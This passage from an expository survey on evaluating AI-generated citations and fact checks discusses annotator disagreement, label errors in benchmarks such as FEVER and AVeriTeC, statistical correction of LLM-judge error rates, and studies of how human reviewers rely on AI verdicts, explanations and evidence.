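Abbas and colleagues asked three graduate students to judge 120 answers from the largest Qwen model. The students saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the automatic label or which value the program had changed. Cohen's kappa between pairs of students ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Kappa between the students' majority vote and the automatic label was 0.66, with 20 disagreements on 116 answers.

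In 18 of the 20, the program traced the answer to the passages, while the students traced it to the model's memory. Fifteen of those answers repeated the false value but also questioned it. For instance, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave the planted year, 2029, and cited two passages, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

Abbas and colleagues think people treat a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake, even when it repeats the passage. But the students may have judged the answer as a whole, while the program considered only the date. The doubt expressed in the answer must have come from the model's memory, so students who took it into account had a good reason to choose "memory".

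The published figures are consistent with a sample containing 60 answers that the program had traced to the passages. Among all such answers by this model, 140 of 364 questioned the source, so a random sample of 60 would include about 23 that did. All 60 gave a false value, but the students overruled the program on 15 of the roughly 23 answers that expressed doubt and on three of the roughly 37 others. A false value alone was evidently not enough to make them choose "memory", although the values that the model questioned may also have been the most absurd.

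The choice of reference makes a large difference. The program labeled 13.3 percent of this model's answers as coming from memory. Excluding answers that express doubt about the source raises this to 20.0 percent. If the students had judged all the answers as they judged the sample, the figure would be about 39 percent.

The figures in Abbas and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the program's labels are closer to the consensus than any single student annotator's, because they compare the program's agreement with the majority to the students' agreement with each other. With two possible labels, the students' pairwise agreement implies that each sided with the majority about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the program, although the students have an advantage because their own votes count toward the majority. The program agrees with individual students about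 as well as another student would, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.64.

### Are people the right reference?

The students could do this task only because the edit let them check whether the value in the answer appeared in the passages. With ordinary answers, where the passages and the model's memory agree, they would have had almost no evidence of which one the model had used. Their kappas therefore don't measure how well assessors would judge the faithfulness of ordinary citations.

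Human annotators helped find a flaw in the experiment. In an earlier round, they disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 answers, 15 of them because the program had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title was recorded as answering from memory. After Abbas and colleagues fixed this and excluded questions that contained the value, the recorded rate of answering from memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

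People can also help decide what should count as using a source, which the *Jersey Shore* answer leaves open, but they can't confirm that a passage caused an answer. It would be better to check a test for that against answers whose origin the experimenter controls. If the passages describe invented people and dates, the model can only have got those details from the passages. If it receives no passages, it has to answer from memory. A test that misidentifies the origin of these answers is faulty, no matter how well annotators agree with it.

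The capital of Germany is still a difficult case, because the model knows the answer and also reads it in the document. Its own knowledge and the document may both contribute to the answer, so asking assessors to choose between "used" and "not used" may be a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, which would suit such cases better, but they leave open how to do it.

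## How does disagreement affect fact checking against retrieved evidence?

Assessors have more to disagree about in fact checking than in citation checking. An assessor who checks a citation is given one sentence and one passage, but in fact checking somebody also has to decide what the claim is and find the evidence. Most automated systems split a text into claims, retrieve evidence for each one, label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and combine the labels into a score for the whole text.

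### One claim, four steps

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The legal drinking age is 18", which is true in the UK and false in the US. Suppose an AI answer about studying in Britain contains this sentence, and Anna and Ben check it.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Nobody under 18 may drink alcohol in Britain | Nobody under 18 may buy alcohol in Britain |
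| Which evidence counts? | Government pages only | Government pages and a guide for foreign students |
| Is a ban on selling alcohol to under-18s enough? | No, because it doesn't cover drinking | Yes |
| Another page allows 16-year-olds wine with a meal if an adult buys it. What now? | The claim is refuted | This is an exception, and the claim is still supported |

A third assessor, Cleo, sees only this sentence of the answer. Cleo assumes it is about the US, where the age is 21, and so also labels it refuted. Anna and Cleo count as agreeing, although they checked different claims.

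The last step can make the disagreement matter more or less. Suppose the answer contains four other claims that everyone accepts. If the score is the number of accepted claims, Ben gives the answer 5 out of 5 and Anna gives it 4 out of 5. But if one refuted claim is enough to fail an answer, Anna fails it and Ben passes it.

### Agreement in the main datasets

Researchers usually test fact-checking systems on datasets that people have labelled. Three of the best known report quite different levels of agreement.

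| Dataset | Where the claims come from | What the assessors labelled | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | people altered sentences from Wikipedia | the claim, after finding evidence in Wikipedia | 0.68 |
| AVeriTeC | 50 fact-checking organisations | the claim, after finding evidence on the web | 0.50 |
| AmbiFC | questions people typed into a search engine | one section of a Wikipedia article at a time | 0.36 |

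Five assessors labelled each of the 7,506 claims behind the FEVER figure. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked the writers to put a single fact in each claim, and they excluded 6.6 percent of the claims as too vague or ambiguous. They also settled some disputes in advance. For example, given the evidence "Shakira is a Colombian singer", assessors were supposed to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" rather than refuted, because a person can have two nationalities.

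*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is more permissive about such inferences. One example is a claim that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, when the evidence puts the figure at 33 percent the day before. An assessor may reason that such a rise in one day is unlikely, even though it is possible. An assessor or system moving from one dataset to the other would therefore need a different standard of sufficient evidence.

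In AVeriTeC, one assessor read a published fact-check, turned its reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. Another assessor saw only the claim, questions and answers, and gave a second verdict. If the verdicts differed, new assessors repeated both steps. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again. About a quarter of the remaining claims had needed the second round.

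To measure agreement, new assessors repeated the work for 100 of the finished claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619, using a version that assumes chance agreement of one in four because there are four possible verdicts. This implies the two sets of verdicts matched on about 71 percent of claims. Fleiss' kappa is lower, at 0.503, because most AVeriTeC claims are false, which raises chance agreement. Both figures are probably too high for fact checking in general, because the most disputed claims had already been removed and the new assessors didn't have to work out again what each claim was.

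*ClaimCheck* (2025) lists systems with accuracies of up to 75.2 percent on AVeriTeC's development set, where always answering "refuted" would score 61 percent. The best system matched the official verdicts about as often as a second group of people did. This comparison is rough because the human figure has a margin of error of about nine points and comes from different claims. Still, as with the human ceiling in search, a much higher accuracy could mean that a system has learned the habits of AVeriTeC's assessors.

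The dataset of Thorne, Glockner and colleagues later became known as AmbiFC. Two people judged each section of a Wikipedia article, and three more judged it if either of the first two found evidence. In the counts of disputed labels, disputes over whether a section was evidence at all were about five times as common as disputes over whether it supported or refuted the claim. Agreement was higher on article introductions, with a kappa of 0.52.

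Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement. Thorne and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 of the labelling tasks and found that assessors had broken the guidelines in 3.2 percent. Many of the claims are open to interpretation. For example, one claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, and the evidence is that the sweet kind has added basil. A cook might consider them different, but a shopper avoiding hot sausage might not.

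### Good evidence that nobody labelled

In search evaluation, a relevant document outside the pool counts as not relevant. Similarly, in fact checking, valid evidence that the assessors missed doesn't count as evidence. A FEVER system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns a complete set of sentences that the assessors marked as evidence.

Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence the assessors had missed by asking experts to search all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The regular assessors had found 72 percent of the experts' evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert listed 34 sentences, most of them about his films. A system that returns a sentence about a film the regular assessor left out gets no credit, although its label and evidence are both right.

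Evidence that the assessors missed does more harm when the official label is "not enough info". A system that finds this evidence will label the claim supported or refuted and lose the point. The scoring therefore favours a system that searches worse and finds nothing, because it answers "not enough info" and gets the point without having to return any evidence.

After the 2018 FEVER competition, volunteers from the teams and three organisers checked some of the evidence that the systems had returned. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that the checkers found 308 new sets of evidence among 618 claims. They also found 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that Wikipedia did support or refute. Only three claims had a wrong "supported" or "refuted" label.

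The 87 claims are 14 percent of those checked, but the share in the whole test set is probably lower, because the volunteers drew their sample from claims that at least one system had got wrong and favoured those that many had. They also mostly checked evidence from the better systems, so adding it to the test set helps those systems and others that search like them. A later system with a new way of searching may still find evidence that nobody has labelled.

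On the open web, no one can list all the good evidence for a claim. AVeriTeC therefore gives credit for evidence worded similarly enough to the assessors' questions and answers. A system whose evidence falls below the threshold scores zero for that claim, even if its verdict is right. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that many claims can be verified in more than one way. They also supply about 1,000 web articles per claim so that different systems can search the same material. An evaluator still can't tell from this which articles contain good evidence.

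### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Newer benchmarks combine many older datasets, along with their different rules and mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined how this affects the ranking of fact-checking models. They took examples from 14 datasets, including several about summaries and cited answers, and reduced the labels to whether or not the document supports the statement. They removed statements that a language model classified as unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and kept 1,749 examples, with equal numbers of each label.

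Reading all of these closely would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues used models to pick out the suspicious ones:

1. Four language models labelled every example and gave their reasons. At least one contradicted the official label on 40 percent of the examples.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the reasoning behind these contradictions. Examples stayed in only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
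3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these, along with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

They concluded that 117 official labels were wrong, that 159 examples were ambiguous, and that the model was wrong on the remaining 68. Mislabeled and ambiguous examples thus made up 16 percent of the collection. In one ambiguous example, a reader has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others contained an incomplete name or a rounded number.

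Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine models again. They used macro F1, which here is 100 times the average of positive and negative agreement with the official labels.

| Model | Before | After | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | stays 1st |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
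| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

MiniCheck changed order with three larger models, while the other four models kept their places. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.83, a noticeable change that comes entirely from MiniCheck.

The cleaned labels may also be biased toward large language models. A label was reviewed only if one of four such models had contradicted it, so wrong labels that all four agreed with were never checked. The reviewers also saw the model's argument before they decided. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and may make similar mistakes. Most of the changes also went in one direction, with the number of examples labeled "not supported" falling from about 870 to 693 and the number of supported ones rising slightly. Language models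 were more lenient than people in the TREC citation tests too, so some of the changes may reflect the models' lower standard.

The selection also helps to explain a strange result on the 159 ambiguous examples. Measured against the official labels, o1 scored only 9.4, far below the 50 or so that guessing would give on a balanced set, and MiniCheck came first with 30.9. Seo and colleagues had chosen these examples because a large language model disagreed with the official label, so similar models were bound to do badly on them. The datasets may also follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, as Seo and colleagues suspect.

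The label "ambiguous" was itself partly a matter of opinion. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of the 344 examples, and an example counted as ambiguous unless both gave the same answer and saw nothing debatable. Another pair of readers would probably have removed a somewhat different set. A blind check of a random sample from all 1,749 examples would show how many errors the models missed, and whether MiniCheck still drops when the readers haven't seen a model's argument.

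### When two models agree

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used models to assign most of the labels from the start. Its dataset contains 800 claims from peer reviews of machine learning papers, such as "No ablation study is provided". (An ablation study removes parts of a system to see what each contributes.) GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled the claims as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They labelled them once using the discussion between the reviewers and the paper's authors, and once using the reviewed paper itself.

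The two models agreed on 60.0 percent of the claims when they used the discussion and on 57.4 percent when they used the paper. When they disagreed, a person saw both labels without knowing which model had given which, and chose one or assigned a different label. The person rejected both labels in 8 to 10 percent of these cases.

Nobody reviewed the other claims at this stage. If both models missed an ablation study in an appendix, or both treated an author's polite reply as an admission, the wrong label went into the dataset.

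A separate audit gives some idea of how often the models agreed on a wrong label. Two people labelled 300 of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, and their agreed labels matched the dataset's on 271. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 29 mismatches were on claims where the models had agreed. If the models agreed on 60 percent of the audited claims, as they did overall, they agreed on 180. If the mismatches were spread evenly across the audit, the error rate on those 180 would be about 10 percent. If the person who settled the disagreements was always right, all 29 mismatches would be among the 180, and the error rate would be 16 percent. Separating the audited claims the models agreed on from those a person settled would give the actual rate.

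The audit also seems to cover only the discussion-based labels. The paper describes the audited labels as discussion-based in one place and paper-based in another, but 13 percent of them are "not determined", which is close to the rate for discussion-based labels (10.5 percent) and far from the rate for paper-based labels (45 percent).

This matters because the two sets of labels hardly agree. They match on 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9 percent. Given how often each label occurs in the two sets, chance alone would produce 20.4 percent agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.02. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues release the 175 claims as a "high-agreement" subset with more reliable labels, but chance would have produced a subset of nearly the same size. One set evidently measures whether the authors conceded a point in the discussion, and the other whether the paper contains the evidence. The high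 audit score for one set is therefore not evidence that the other is reliable.

### Reports about news articles

Systems in TREC's 2025 DRAGUN track write reports of up to 250 words to help readers judge for themselves whether a news article is trustworthy, instead of giving a true-or-false verdict. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke explain how assessors scored the reports for 30 articles. Three assessors researched each article separately and wrote down the questions a reader should ask, with short answers. One of them, the primary assessor, merged the three lists and later judged whether each report contained the answers.

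The assessors could use the whole web, so the evaluation was not limited to what the systems retrieved, and a report could lose points for missing a fact that no system had found. But some of the answers may not be in the collection that the systems had to cite.

The track's organisers don't report how much the three assessors agreed on the questions or the reports. Their lists could easily differ. For an article in *The Verge* about the lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple, the final list includes "What is The Verge?" among the questions a reader must know the answer to. One of the expected answers is that the site leans slightly left, according to a website that rates media bias. Another assessor might consider that rating an opinion, or give the question less weight. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing the three original lists, because the merged list doesn't show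 where they differed.

The published agreement figures compare people with a language model. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) had GPT-OSS 120B judge the same reports using the assessors' list. The model's ranking of 26 runs correlated with the assessors' ranking at a tau of 0.872. On single answers, the model and the assessor agreed 86.7 percent of the time, but the assessors had marked 86.4 percent of answers as absent from the report, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have agreed with them about as often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50.

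In a companion task, systems proposed questions that a reader should ask, and tau was only 0.678, perhaps partly because the judgments were incomplete. For each question on the list, assessors compared at most two of a system's ten questions, chosen by other models as the closest matches, and the rest got no credit. GPT-OSS compared all ten, so it could credit a good match that no assessor had seen.

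### One label or several?

When assessors still disagree about a claim, a dataset can include all their labels or only the majority label. Suppose three of five people label the drinking-age claim supported and two label it refuted. With only the majority label, a system that answers "refuted" scores zero, the same as if all five had chosen "supported". If the dataset includes all five labels, an evaluator can give the system 0.4 points, or report results separately for disputed and undisputed claims.

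Keeping the votes also keeps difficult claims in the test. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims from AVeriTeC after its assessors twice failed to agree on them, but users will ask about claims like these too. A system could do well on the remaining claims and still be far too confident about disputed ones.

However, a dissenting vote may be a mistake. If one of five assessors misses the last sentence of a passage, their label looks like a minority opinion, and a system that repeats the mistake gets partial credit. Five votes are also only a rough measure of opinion. If 70 percent of all qualified assessors would label a claim supported, a random group of five will still have a majority against that label 16 percent of the time. And when the labeling instructions settle the question, as FEVER's do for Shakira's nationality, a vote that contradicts them is an error that should be corrected.

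Settling on one label works best when assessors have to give reasons, because someone who overlooked a sentence can then change their mind. Statistical methods don't give assessors that chance. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues merged the AmbiFC votes with MACE, a program that estimates each assessor's reliability from everyone's labels and gives more weight to the reliable ones. An assessor who consistently applies a stricter standard than the others may therefore lose influence without making a mistake.

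Disagreement between sources is different from disagreement between assessors, and a dataset can record conflicting sources even with one label per claim. AVeriTeC gives 6 to 8 percent of its claims a fourth verdict, which covers conflicting evidence and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. AmbiFC labels each section of an article separately, and 15 percent of its claims have both a supporting and a refuting section, often because the answer depends on the place or time. For example, assessors can correctly label a section on British law as supporting the drinking-age claim and one on American law as refuting it.

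In such cases, it may be better to add the missing context to the claim than to count votes. AVeriTeC's assessors do this before anyone looks for evidence, since nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing the country. If Anna and Ben had both received "In Britain, shops may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18", they would probably have agreed. But the label would apply to the completed claim, while the reader of the AI answer still sees only "The legal drinking age is 18".

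## What does disagreement do to pass marks and to decisions on single answers?

Changing the assessor can reverse the decision about whether a system is good enough, even if the ranking of systems stays the same. Suppose a hospital will deploy only systems whose average citation support is at least 0.60. In the TREC 2024 comparison, average support was 0.53 with the assessors' labels and 0.64 with GPT-4o's, so a typical run would have failed with the first set of labels and passed with the second, although the two rankings were similar. Kendall's tau doesn't change when all systems' scores shift by the same amount, but such a shift can move a system across a fixed pass mark.

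Two assessors may also rank the candidates in completely different orders and still pass all of them, if every candidate scores above 0.90. A high tau in a validation study therefore does little to show whether an evaluation can enforce a pass mark. The evaluator has to know how far the scores would move with different labels and how close the systems are to the mark.

Errors can't average out in a decision about one answer, so the evaluator needs to know how often a checker (a person or program that flags unsupported claims) misses unsupported claims and how often it flags supported ones.

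### What a flag rate means

Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of unsupported claims and clears 85 percent of supported ones. It checks 10,000 claims, 5 percent of which are unsupported.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Supported | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,875 | 8,125 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 18.75 percent of claims as unsupported, almost four times the true rate of 5 percent, and only 24 percent of its flags are right. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on supported claims produces most of the flags. The checker is much more reliable when it clears a claim, since only 0.6 percent of cleared claims are unsupported. If 40 percent of all claims were unsupported, 80 percent of the same checker's flags would be right.

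An evaluator who knows the checker's error rates can work back to the true rate. Some flags are catches and the rest are false alarms:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

which here is (0.1875 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.05. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the checker must do better than guessing. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

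In practice nobody knows the two error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample that people have labelled and reporting a confidence interval. The interval can be wide. With 200 supported claims in the sample, the estimated false alarm rate will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate is 15 percent, an estimate of 17.5 percent gives a corrected rate of 1.7 percent, and an estimate of 12.5 percent gives 8.1 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the same system could pass or fail depending on which supported claims were in the sample.

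Weak checkers make this worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the TREC 2024 assessors' labels are the reference and "no support" counts as unsupported, the denominator for GPT-4o is about 0.33, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a three-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction also depends on who labelled the sample. Suppose the figures above come from Anna's labels. Ben is stricter and rejects another 500 borderline claims. The checker had flagged 300 of them.

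| Labels used | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Corrected rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 90% | 15% | 5% | 24% |
| Ben's | 75% | 12.5% | 10% | 40% |

The checker's output is identical in both rows. The formula estimates the share of claims that Anna or Ben would reject after reading all 10,000, so it removes the checker's errors relative to one assessor but not the disagreement between assessors. PPI++, another method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers, has the same limit because it starts from the share of claims that people rejected in the sample. It then adjusts that share according to how the checker's flag rate differs between the sample and the full set.

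A checker that rarely flags anything does not by itself show that errors are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge for AI agents that handle transactions in production. The judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and the paper concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If people had shown that the judge catches one in five individual errors, zero flags in 10,000 cases would imply an error rate of at most about 0.15 percent. That limit doesn't follow from detecting a fifth of the patterns, because a judge that fails to recognise one kind of error will miss every instance of it, however common it is.

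The paper also treats any nonzero rate from such a judge as an undercount. That holds only if missed errors outnumber false alarms. The example with 10,000 claims has 1,425 false alarms and 50 misses, so the reported rate is far too high.

### Has the rate worsened since last month?

When an evaluator compares a system's results from two months, the checker's errors might affect both months equally. If so, the reported rate of unsupported claims moves in the right direction, but by less than the true rate. A true rise from 5 to 7 percent raises the reported rate from 18.75 to 20.25 percent. With 1,000 claims checked each month, the difference between two months' reported rates typically varies by about 1.8 points through chance alone, so an evaluator could easily miss this 1.5-point rise.

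The checker's error rates may also change when the system does. Suppose a new version writes longer sentences that combine several sources and are harder to check. The share of unsupported claims is still 5 percent, but the checker now clears only 80 percent of the supported ones. It therefore flags 23.5 percent of all claims. Correcting that figure with last month's error rates gives 11.3 percent, more than twice the true share.

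Reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each model's output, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic factuality metrics misestimate different systems by inconsistent amounts, which is evidence against relying on this assumption. The assumption matters most when the differences between models are small. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The same result could occur if the judge had a slightly higher false alarm rate on the newer model's answers.

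New human labels can also cause a false alarm. If Anna labelled last month's sample and Ben labels this month's, the corrected rate rises from 5 to 10 percent even though the system hasn't changed.

### When the reference labels are wrong

The labels people use to test a checker also contain mistakes. Suppose one checker is truly right on 95 percent of claims and another on 90 percent, and 15 percent of the reference labels are wrong at random. With two possible labels, a checker matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong.

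measured accuracy = true accuracy × 0.85 + (1 − true accuracy) × 0.15

The better checker's measured accuracy is therefore 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 81.5 percent, and the other's is 0.765 + 0.015 = 78 percent. Even a perfect checker would score only 85 percent, so a 90 percent pass mark would exclude every accurate checker.

Random errors preserve the order, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. If both checkers label the same claims, detecting the smaller gap with equal confidence takes about twice as many claims. Someone who knows that 15 percent of the labels are randomly wrong can recover the true accuracies by subtracting 0.15 from the measured ones and dividing the results by 0.70.

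Errors that follow a pattern can make a weak checker score higher than a better one. For instance, a hurried assessor and a weak checker may both accept any passage on the right topic, so the checker's mistakes count as correct. The table covers the case where the better checker's mistakes are still unrelated to those in the labels.

| Weaker checker's mistakes | Better checker measures | Weaker checker measures |
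|---|---|---|
| unrelated to the wrong labels | 81.5% | 78% |
| half fall on wrongly labelled claims | 81.5% | 85% |
| all fall on wrongly labelled claims | 81.5% | 95% |

The weaker checker scores higher than the better one once about a third of its mistakes coincide with wrong labels. Adding more test claims would only make this wrong result look more certain. Subtracting 0.15 from the measured accuracy and dividing by 0.70 wouldn't correct it either, and in the bottom row would give the weaker checker an accuracy of 114 percent.

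Seo and colleagues' cleanup of the benchmark suggests that real label errors are not random. It raised o1's score much more than MiniCheck's. The two checkers are similarly accurate, so random errors should have lowered their scores by about the same amount. Part of the difference may come from how Seo and colleagues chose the suspicious labels.

Even random label errors seriously distort results when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose people mislabel 15 percent of the sample used to correct the flag rate in the first example. They wrongly reject 15 percent of the many supported claims, so 77 percent of the claims they call unsupported are actually supported. Measured against these labels, the checker appears to catch only 32 percent of unsupported claims instead of 90. The formula then returns a "corrected" rate of 18.5 percent instead of the true 5 percent, because these people would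 reject 18.5 percent of all claims.

### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Organisations often have people review a machine's verdicts before acting on them. The reviewer's judgment may then not be independent because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a value or opinion one has seen first.

In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a supposed AI system's verdict on each case, which contradicted the testimony in the third. One group gave its own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other gave it afterwards.

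In the third case, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing the wrong verdict were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the verdict and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2 percent chose the right answer. In the other group, 34.2 percent did so at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 people confirmed the wrong verdict, so many of the others must have settled on "medium". Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong verdict moved people's judgments part of the way towards it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on evaluation practice, cites the experiment as showing that this order of work usually leads to blind agreement, which is not what the experiment found. A wrong verdict could have the same partial effect on citation judgments, where an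 assessor who would have chosen "none" could compromise on "partial".

A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony gave similar results. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 28.2 for people who had already seen it. The final decisions were again about equally poor in both groups. Correct AI verdicts helped people in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second.

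These were laypeople judging invented crimes, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to fact checking. Their direction is consistent with TREC 2024, where assessors who saw GPT-4o's support labels agreed with it more often than assessors who worked from scratch. The essay also points out the risk that if developers use reviewers' corrections to improve the judge, the judge learns from labels it has already influenced.

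*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that people in a simulated medical task adopted less of an AI's bias after being warned that it could err. Whether the AI produced false positives or false negatives made no detectable difference to how readily they followed it.

### Reviewing with sources and evidence

Citations should make a reviewer less reliant on trusting the AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

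In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. Each person worked from the full article, three retrieved passages or an LLM's explanation.

The other two experiments used an AI fact-checker. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use the AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and they could open two pieces of evidence in the same window. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate sentences written by Google's Gemini. The table covers 280 sentences on which the AI checker had low confidence. Reviewers rated these with and without the evidence it had found, but did not see its verdict.

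| Study | Help available | Reviewers right when the AI was right | Reviewers right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | both | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| Irons and colleagues | full article | about 91% | about 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | retrieved passages | about 84% | about 81% |
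| Irons and colleagues | LLM explanation | about 98% | about 40% |
| Warren and colleagues | verdict and two documents | 73.4% | 64.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | none | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The figures for Irons and colleagues follow from their published averages for accuracy and acceptance. For Warren and colleagues, the last column counts people who declined to use a wrong verdict. The levels can't be compared across studies, partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot.

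In each study, evidence helped people with less risk of misleading them than explanations did. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links improved people's accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, while an explanation without links made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0 percent of the time when they had clicked and 24.2 percent when they hadn't. More careful people may click more often, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

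Putting the evidence in the same window may reduce over-reliance. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants overall still relied on 35.7 percent of the wrong verdicts. Explanations did not significantly change that figure, but participants who received them opened all the documents less often. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance.

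Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Irons and colleagues' three groups were right about 85.7 percent of the time with the full article, 83.1 percent with passages and 80.8 percent with LLM explanations, and the differences were not significant. But the explanation group accepted about 60 percent of the wrong details, compared with 19 percent for the passage group. If only 5 percent of the details had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been about 95 percent accurate and the passage group about 84 percent, even though the explanation group would still have missed most of the errors.

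That comparison is somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. An AI prompted to look for errors might have misled people less.

Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance on sentences where their checker was unsure. Showing the checker's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence significantly lowered people's accuracy when the checker was wrong. Showing only search results and quotes improved accuracy when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit on questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

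Jain and colleagues also tested combining human raters with an AI checker. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI checker alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6 percent. Having raters judge only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent when the raters had the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new ones. The reference labels came from other human raters, and if those raters made some of the same mistakes, the human judgments would look more accurate than they were.

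In a later round, more experienced raters reached 90.3 percent in combination with the AI without seeing any of its evidence. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Some of the earlier gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice.

### How developers use grounded fact checking

In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access graded factual claims in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It marked 4.5 percent of claims as incorrect for GPT-5's reasoning model and 12.7 percent for its predecessor, o3 (chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*).

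People who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than people did. As with relevance and support, inspecting disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the people and the grader both made.

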